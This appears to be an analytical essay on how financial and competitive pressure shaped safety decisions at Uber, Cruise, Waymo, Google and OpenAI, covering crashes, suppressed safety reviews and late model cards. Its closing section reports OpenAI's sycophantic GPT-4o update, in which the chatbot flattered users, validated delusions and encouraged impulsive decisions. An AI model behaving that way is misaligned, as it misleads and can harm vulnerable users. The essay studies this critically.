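Uber was shorter of time than of money. It had planned to launch a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Fortune (2018), but its cars were far from ready. 12News, drawing on the same investigation, reports that they were struggling to go 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo's cars in California went about 5,600 miles. Companies drive on different roads and count interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap.

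Employees also had a more immediate worry. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing the unit, and Business Insider reports that staff were anxious to impress him with a test ride planned for April 2018. In a separate article, employees told Business Insider that this ride was part of the reason for turning off emergency braking. They spoke anonymously, and Uber gave the investigators a different reason, its concern about false alarms. Both could be true, since braking hard for no reason would have spoiled the demonstration. If the employees were right, the danger came from being close to a target, in this case a smooth ride for the chief executive, as it seems to have done at airlines and at companies near their profit forecasts.

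Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email that warned Uber's top management before the fatal crash (which was in March, not April) that the cars had frequent accidents. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, usually from behind. The other drivers may have been at fault, but the test cars may also have slowed down when the drivers behind did not expect it.

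Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it used two operators and limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. In December 2020 it sold the unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash was only one reason for the sale. The pandemic had cut demand for Uber's ordinary rides, and Efrati had found earlier that year that the unit was nowhere near building a reliable driverless car.

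### Cruise and General Motors

GM was profitable and more than a century old when it bought Cruise in 2016, but it wanted Cruise for future sales. The two companies told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030, which would have required revenue to more than double every year. By the autumn of 2023, Cruise had expanded from San Francisco to Phoenix, Austin and Houston and was preparing to open in more cities.

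On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. Cruise said the car could not avoid hitting her. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

In meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. They did not mention the dragging aloud, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing it. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports these details from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Self Drive News attributes the suspension to Cruise's incomplete disclosure.

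Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, according to CBT News. That conclusion needs some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

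No published evidence shows that the revenue targets led Cruise's staff to keep quiet, but they did have a lot to protect, because the whole expansion depended on permits that regulators could revoke. Under the decision rule, the threat of losing a permit is a reason to prevent accidents, but after an accident it becomes a reason to hide what happened, as large damages did at DuPont.

The fines were small compared with GM's spending on Cruise. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise faced a possible state penalty of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise between 2016 and the end of 2024, or over $3 million a day, so the full penalty would have equalled about half a day's spending. The suspension did far more damage. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service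 in every city and that its chief executive resigned. Cruise also lost nine other leaders and laid off 24% of its workforce.

GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so Cruise might have closed eventually even without the collision. Having a rich, mature parent had not freed Cruise from pressure to grow, and GM had set some of the targets itself.

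### Waymo's slow start and rapid growth

Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, six years before Uber set up its unit. Google, and later its parent company Alphabet, paid for the project alone until 2020, when outside investors joined. A further round in 2024 raised $5.6 billion. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with no human driver in February 2023, about 14 years after the project began.

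Waymo's total driverless mileage has since doubled about every five months, reaching 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The service now runs in 15 cities.

Waymo also has new rivals. Amazon's Zoox has opened in Las Vegas, and Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee monitoring each car from inside. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), making them more expensive. The extra sensors are a waste of money if cameras alone turn out to be just as safe. But if the sensors make Waymo's cars safer, Waymo is paying for a safety measure that Tesla does without, and Tesla's lower costs could make it harder for Waymo to keep doing so.

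### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the table are approximate and are calculated from its figures for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
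| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Waymo's staff produce the comparison, but outsiders can check it. US law requires companies to report such crashes, Waymo publishes the list it used, and the methods have passed peer review.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the figures in the table. Many minor injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction in such crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone. Waymo's mileage is too low to judge deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths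 per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over this distance.

The comparison group is also fairly easy to beat because it includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. That is the right group for judging how Waymo affects the roads as they are now, but a sober driver in a new Volvo would be a harder test. Quartz (2026) adds that the data come only from city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

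Waymo's rapid growth has not made its injury record visibly worse. The reduction in serious injuries was 85% after about 56 million miles and is now 95%. A driverless fleet may largely avoid the problem of inexperience that new airlines faced, because new cars run the same software as old ones, but this also means that a software mistake affects every car.

### Freeways, school buses and recalls

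Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where it has had some of its worst recent problems. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, which led to restrictions and a recall. In November three more cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another appeared to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

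Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets, although the order covered only California. This was its second halt on the state's freeways in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A company spokesperson told Paoletto (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026) that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that the wider pause would let Waymo evaluate its performance. The pause outside California is a unilateral safety cost, because Waymo gives up rides that its rivals can still sell. But other states might have imposed their own bans, so Waymo may have given up less than it seems.

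The following week, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other police officers directing traffic by hand. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for police directing traffic but was still working on the one for closed freeway lanes.

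Waymo has had a longer-running problem with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, but most of the violations happened after the update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is now examining whether the update worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

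These failures are consistent with the low injury rate, because the table doesn't count a car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody. But such a car still puts workers at risk, and the repeated failures raise the question of whether Waymo should have stopped using freeways until it had a fix that worked.

### Did patient capital make Waymo safer?

Alphabet could afford to wait, and a company it backs is unlikely to face a financing constraint. But Uber and GM also spent billions, and a second operator or a safety manager would have added very little to either company's spending. If Alphabet's money made the difference, it did so by letting Waymo test for years without promising a driverless service by December.

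The effect of a patient owner is hard to separate from that of an early start. When Herzberg died, Waymo's project was nine years old and Uber's was three, so Waymo might have been ahead under any owner. Waymo also had a technical lead. In 2017 its cars in California went more than 5,500 miles between interventions, compared with 1,200 for GM's. Better engineers or a better design could explain that lead, although a patient owner may also have made it easier to attract good engineers and let them build in extra safeguards.

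Cruise is a harder case for the theory. It began in 2013 and took nine years to open a driverless service to the public, fairly close to Waymo's 11. GM had also been funding Cruise for seven years when the collision happened, and if Cruise had succeeded, people would probably now describe GM as a patient investor.

This is a form of survivorship bias. Ford and Volkswagen put billions into another developer, Argo AI, and closed it in 2022 even though it had not had a disaster like Uber's or Cruise's. Investors look patient when their investment succeeds. Alphabet has never had to decide whether to keep funding Waymo after a crash like the one in Tempe, so Waymo's good record may have kept Alphabet patient as much as Alphabet's patience produced that record.

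Regulation doesn't explain the difference between the three companies. Waymo started in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, under the same light rules as Uber, and has driven 92 million driverless miles there, more than in any other area. In San Francisco, it had the same regulators as Cruise. Stricter rules might still have saved Herzberg, for example by requiring a second operator or a safety plan before Uber could test on public roads.

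Chance matters too. Cruise's collision began when a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of Cruise's car. A Waymo car could have been there instead, and nobody knows whether it would also have pulled forward. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Uber's crash, because Uber had removed several safeguards and its operators constantly had to take over from the cars.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence against a strong version of the claim. Waymo still had the same rich parent, yet it kept driving on freeways until a regulator stopped it for a problem it had already tried to fix. Patient capital probably made it easier for Waymo to wait before launching, but it did not guarantee caution once Waymo had a market to win. A better test would be to compare what managers at each company did when a safety check failed shortly before a planned launch, but the companies keep most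 of those records private.

### What an accident costs, and who pays

Uber lost nine months of road testing. At its average rate, its self-driving unit would have spent about $375 million in that time. Some of that money paid for useful work, such as simulations and better software, so $375 million is an upper limit on the waste. A second operator in each Tempe car, at $15 million a year, would have paid for itself if it had lowered the annual chance of such a halt by about four percentage points. Managers who believed a serious crash was very unlikely could have rejected that expense even without a deadline.

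Cruise lost its entire driverless service, while Waymo has so far lost only its freeway rides and the money it spent on recalls. Regulators faced a different problem with Cruise, because one of its cars had badly injured someone and they believed the company had withheld facts. For Uber, Cruise and Waymo, being kept off the road cost more than any published fine, as being grounded did for ValuJet.

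An accident can also hurt or help a firm's rivals. Customers and regulators may conclude that the whole technology is dangerous, which hurts every firm. Or they may blame one company, whose rivals can then take its customers.

The first effect appeared to a small degree after the Tempe crash, when Toyota and Nvidia paused their own road tests within ten days. But Arizona suspended only Uber, and Fortune reported that week that the state had no plans to change its hands-off approach to the industry. NTSB later recommended requiring every company testing such cars to submit a safety assessment, and NHTSA (2020) replied the following March. From 2021, NHTSA required all of these companies to report crashes. That rule places little burden on a careful company, and it lets outsiders check Waymo's figures.

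The second effect seems to have been stronger after Cruise's collision. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating, and most of the 25-fold growth in Waymo's weekly rides came while its main competitor in San Francisco was off the road. Waymo might have grown nearly as fast anyway, but there is no sign that Cruise's mistake hurt it much.

A firm has much less incentive to reduce risk when its competitors share the losses from its accidents. Suppose five equal firms share a market and a serious accident would destroy $10 billion of future profits. If the firm responsible bears the whole loss, a measure that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $100 million to it. If regulators instead shut down all five firms for the same period, each loses $2 billion, and the measure is worth only $20 million to the firm that pays for it. The other four firms together gain $80 million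 without spending anything.

Punishing only the firm responsible therefore gives each company more reason to be careful. It also lets a careful company profit from a careless rival's accident, which partly makes up for the sales it loses by moving slowly. The careful company benefits only if it is still in business when the accident happens and regulators can tell which firm was at fault.

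## Google before and after ChatGPT

Alphabet, which paid for Waymo's years of testing, was also slow to release a chatbot. Its subsidiary Google had built one by 2021 but did not open one to the public until March 2023, four months after a much smaller company, OpenAI, launched ChatGPT. Google's wealth and technology hardly changed around that launch, so its behaviour is a fair test of whether a mature firm stays cautious after a rival succeeds.

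### LaMDA

In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which could hold a conversation on almost any subject, as ChatGPT later did. To make it safer, Google paid people to label its replies, then trained it to score its own drafts and discard those that scored badly. In January 2022 Google's researchers reported that this had helped, but LaMDA still did worse than people on safety and on supporting its claims with sources.

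Two of the engineers who built the chatbot wanted to release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned them down several times, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022 Google let some members of the public try LaMDA, but only in an app that limited it to a few narrow tasks.

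ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Soon afterwards, Google's employees asked at a company meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. According to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2022), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and of moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo contrasts Google with smaller AI companies that had little to lose.

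This is the franchise-value argument in the executives' own words.

### Safety, reputation and advertising

Google also had an advertising business to protect. Its search business, which earns money mainly by showing advertisements beside the results, brought in $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements. Android Authority, drawing on a New York Times report, noted that Google's own chatbot could take business from its search engine. A 5% drop in search revenue would have cost Google about $8 billion a year.

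Concern for users, the brand and advertising all favoured waiting, so we can't infer from the decision which mattered most. The best evidence that safety was a real concern is the researchers' measurements, which showed that LaMDA fell short on it. Google's size also made caution more reasonable. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and each user asks one question a day. A service with a million users, as ChatGPT had in early December 2022, would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day, while one with a billion users would give a million.

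But Microsoft, which was older and more profitable than Google, behaved differently. On 7 February 2023 it announced a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also had a reputation to lose, but Bing had only a small share of the search market. This suggests that Google's caution had something to do with its advertising business, and that being large and established was not enough to make a company wait.

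The same motive can first delay a release and then hurry it. Suppose a new product would earn a firm $1 billion a year, but would take $3 billion from its existing business and do an expected $2 billion of damage to its reputation. With no rival, the firm would lose $4 billion by releasing the product, so it waits. Then a competitor launches a similar product. Releasing its own would now save the firm $8 billion of its existing business, leaving it $4 billion better off than if it waited. The product is no safer than before, and the expected damage to the firm's reputation is still $2 billion.

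A start-up with no existing business would not have had Google's $3 billion incentive to wait or its $8 billion incentive to hurry. So a mature firm may be more cautious than a start-up until a competitor threatens its main business, and less cautious afterwards.

### From alarm to Bard in ten weeks

In December 2022 Pichai declared a "code red" and moved teams from other projects to AI. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) says Google's executives still sounded cautious in public while the company greatly expanded its work on chatbots. Pichai also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into discussions about AI. By January Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to slides seen by The New York Times.

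Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT launched. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google had not been waiting for a better model.

In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. News of the mistake spread on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Airlines' shares had fallen far less, on average, after fatal crashes.

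Investors had a reason to sell besides Google's mistake. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, and Google's own presentation on 8 February contained little to match it. Bing had also made mistakes in its demonstration, including wrong figures from company accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably when people noticed. Investors were probably worried less about a false statement about a telescope than about Google losing its dominance in search. If so, they were punishing Google for being behind rather than for being careless, which gave its managers a reason to hurry.

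Employees were unhappy too. They questioned Pichai about Bard at a company meeting on 2 March, after a demonstration that Mollman (2023) calls "demoralizing". Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list.

### What happened to the safety reviews

The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google had created a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical. The company also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

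In April the Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's release in March, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The director of their group removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers, according to people who knew about the process. The director replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, and that the edits had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

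Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees and saw internal documents, also reported that the director had overruled the reviewers. One employee had written in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Others had found that Bard gave potentially fatal advice on landing a plane or scuba diving. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that worked on it.

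Google did not deny that the director had edited the risk assessment, though the full document is not public and employees who lose an argument may exaggerate what was at stake. The dispute was over whether the reviewers had the authority to block an experiment, and Google said they did not. Google still reduced the risk with a waiting list and warnings on Bard's page, but it no longer treated the reviewers' doubts as a reason to wait.

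### Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google later renamed Bard to Gemini, after the models that now powered it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and how it had assessed their risks. It published the first version of its safety framework the same month.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed version on 28 April. Fortune reported that one AI governance expert called the first version "meager". Google said that it would publish a fuller safety report only once for each family of models. The same expert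 objected that a version adapted for a special purpose, such as cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the model it is based on.

In August 2025, sixty British members of parliament and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

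Google justified the missing model card by saying that the March release was experimental, much as it had defended Bard's release. The label reflected Google's plans for the products, but the public could use both, so it did not mean that few people were at risk.

Publishing late is a smaller failing than releasing a model without testing it, and nobody has shown that Google skipped the tests. But if the tests were complete, a short summary would have taken little work. Holding the model back until the summary was ready would have meant a three-week delay while Google was competing with OpenAI and others. In the decision rule, almost all of the measure's cost therefore came from the delay.

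### What Google published up to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published the documents for the company's next main model on time. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in the same month as the model and gave more information than earlier cards. The laboratory also published a separate report on the model's most serious risks.

| Model | Release | Safety documents |
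|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experiment | Model card on 16 April, fuller version on 28 April |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Model card in November, plus a separate risk report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Model card in February |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to vetted experts | Explanation on 13 October, full report dated October |

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed a full report for Gemini 3 Pro but none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is consistent with the rule of one report per model family.

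Google was by then under heavy pressure again. Gemini 3 had briefly put it ahead, and OpenAI's chief executive had responded by declaring his own "code red" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). Then Anthropic and OpenAI overtook Google. In April 2026 Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Pichai promised a major new model for June, but it did not appear that month. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, attributes the delay partly to poor morale, so the delay should not count as a safety cost.

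Google had plenty of money when it reorganised its AI work. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had pledged to invest about $205 billion in 2026 and had moved its AI leadership to California to compete better. In the same reorganisation, Google transferred a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports fears inside the company that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. The move was too recent to show whether these fears were justified.

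Yet on 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, because hackers might misuse it. It also gave the US government early access. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control, as well as testing by outsiders.

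Google was behind its rivals and still held back its best model, which is hard to explain if competition had destroyed its caution. But the restriction was only partly a unilateral sacrifice for safety. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) points out that Anthropic had similarly restricted its own most advanced model. The US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend two public models in June, and had since set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release. Google therefore gave up less by waiting than it would have in 2023, and had more to fear from the government if it didn't wait.

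Google also waited only 41 days between withholding Argon and selling an even stronger model. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu calls its strongest model, with leading cybersecurity abilities (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). It made the model available to consumers and businesses on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Six weeks may have been enough to learn from the vetted testers and improve the safeguards, but a company in third place might also have been unwilling to wait much longer.

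### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version in force since April, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to these levels. It may skip the tests for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model has reached a level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it more widely.

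Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that some safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends very strong security against theft for a model that could fully replace any of Google's AI research teams, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt this level of security.

One company's safeguards may achieve little if attackers can use other companies' models. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and each blocks 90% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. If their safeguards fail independently, someone who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting help from at least one. If one company has no safeguards, the attacker can use its model, and the other four companies' spending on safeguards prevents nothing. Unlike in the two-firm game, even managers who didn't care about profit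 would have little reason to adopt such a safeguard alone.

That reasoning fails when one company's model is much more capable than the rest, because an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. It also leaves out the liability and reputational damage the company faces if an attacker happens to choose its model.

When deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable for release, Google may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If one does, releasing Google's model probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but it could lower standards if every developer followed it, because the least careful company to reach a new level of capability would set a standard that the others could cite. Google is not obliged to make this comparison, and no published evidence shows that it has released a model because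 of it, though outsiders would find it hard to tell. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes several of the April changes but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to anyone else.

### Did competition make Google less careful?

The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT's launch led Google to accept more risk. Google kept LaMDA from general release for more than 18 months, then announced a product based on it within ten weeks of the launch. The faster reviews and the edited risk assessment also support this explanation. If Google had decided that chatbots were safer than it had thought, it would not have needed to overrule its own reviewers.

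But Google also learned from ChatGPT that people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which supports a second view, that its early caution was excessive. Google's products later made some very public errors. In 2024 its search engine advised people to put glue on pizza, and it had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people after the model produced historically absurd ones. Search revenue still rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, to $198 billion. The executives who feared for the brand in 2022 seem to have overestimated the danger. Their caution also lost Google a lead in chatbots and the two engineers who had wanted to release one. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both engineers back.

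This evidence concerns harm to Google, though, and a company can keep its customers while its product harms some of them. We can't conclude that the risks themselves were smaller than feared without knowing how many people acted on bad advice from Bard, and nobody has counted. No disaster followed Bard's release, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions about chatbots of that generation, but the safeguards Google added while it waited may be part of the reason. We also can't infer much about Argon from Bard's record, because a model that can find flaws in hospital software poses a different kind of danger from a chatbot that makes a factual error about a telescope.

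Protecting its business is the motive that fits Google's decisions in both 2023 and 2026. In 2021 that meant keeping LaMDA inside the company, and in 2023 it meant releasing Bard before the reviewers were satisfied. By September 2026 a hacking scandal or a government ban had become a more serious threat to the business than falling a few more weeks behind Anthropic. Genuine concern about hackers could also have led to the same decision on Argon. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if Google had to choose between a dangerous release and a long delay while its rivals were free to sell.

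## OpenAI: safety decisions during rapid growth

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group that worried about the dangers of AI. Its launch of ChatGPT hurried Google into releasing a chatbot, and within three years OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, a valuation of $500 billion and a new for-profit structure. It is a growth-stage firm, and several of its safety measures used computing power, lost it users or took time. Outsiders can partly measure these effects.

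### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the work.

Both resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying that other research groups would take over its work. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing about half a dozen people who knew the team, Fortune magazine reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

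The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and none that it bought later, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI apparently found even that too much to give. Chips that the team used could not also run ChatGPT or train the next model, and chips were so scarce that OpenAI could not quickly buy more. A company with plenty of cash can therefore behave as if it were short of money. OpenAI also did not publish how much computing power each team used, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its promise.

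### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

To train a chatbot, a developer has it write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's scores combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

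A modest weight on approval can reverse the ranking of two replies. Suppose an honest reply to someone's bad business plan scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins on quality alone, but if approval counts for 30% of the score, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI normally checked an update in several ways. Automated tests measured personality and skills such as maths and coding. Experienced employees did a "vibe check" by chatting with the model. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old one.

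The April update did well in the automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, so managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers had made many versions of the update. According to four employees, one version, called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

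The two accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but left it out of its formal results. If managers knew about the discussion, they overruled a specific warning, as Google's managers did with Bard.

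A test for sycophancy would have cost OpenAI very little. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI had already published guidelines against flattery by its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. Acting on the test result would have been more expensive, because OpenAI would have had to give up the version that brought most users back.

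Users started complaining at once. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a roughly day-long return to the previous version, from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that this version was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in maths, science and coding. It did not release a less flattering model, GPT-5, until August.

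OpenAI lost little by undoing the change that had embarrassed it, because HH had been out for only a few days. It left the earlier change in place for more than three months; undoing that one would have made ChatGPT worse at things people paid for.

### Usage as a goal

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT's audience closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

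OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that OpenAI looks at return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This is often true, since someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet on Monday will probably come back on Tuesday. But a lonely person who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day also comes back, and by this measure both count as successes.

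In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. These findings don't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a company that adjusts its product to increase use will partly be tailoring it to people who are struggling.

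The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Among 800 million weekly users, many would have had a crisis anyway, so we can't tell from this count how often ChatGPT was a cause. OpenAI's analysis found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. If ChatGPT made matters worse for 1% of them, that would be 5,600 people.

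Customers can push firms towards safety if they can see it and want it. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, but in the A/B test they preferred it. The backlash against HH came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who found its praise ridiculous. The March version also did harm by telling some people that their delusions were true, but its flattery was less obvious, most of its users were happy with it, and it caused no comparable outcry. Customer pressure therefore corrected HH much faster than the March version.

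GPT-5 validated people less and challenged delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it could still miss a harmful pattern that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again for people who wanted that. Customers can now choose ChatGPT's personality.

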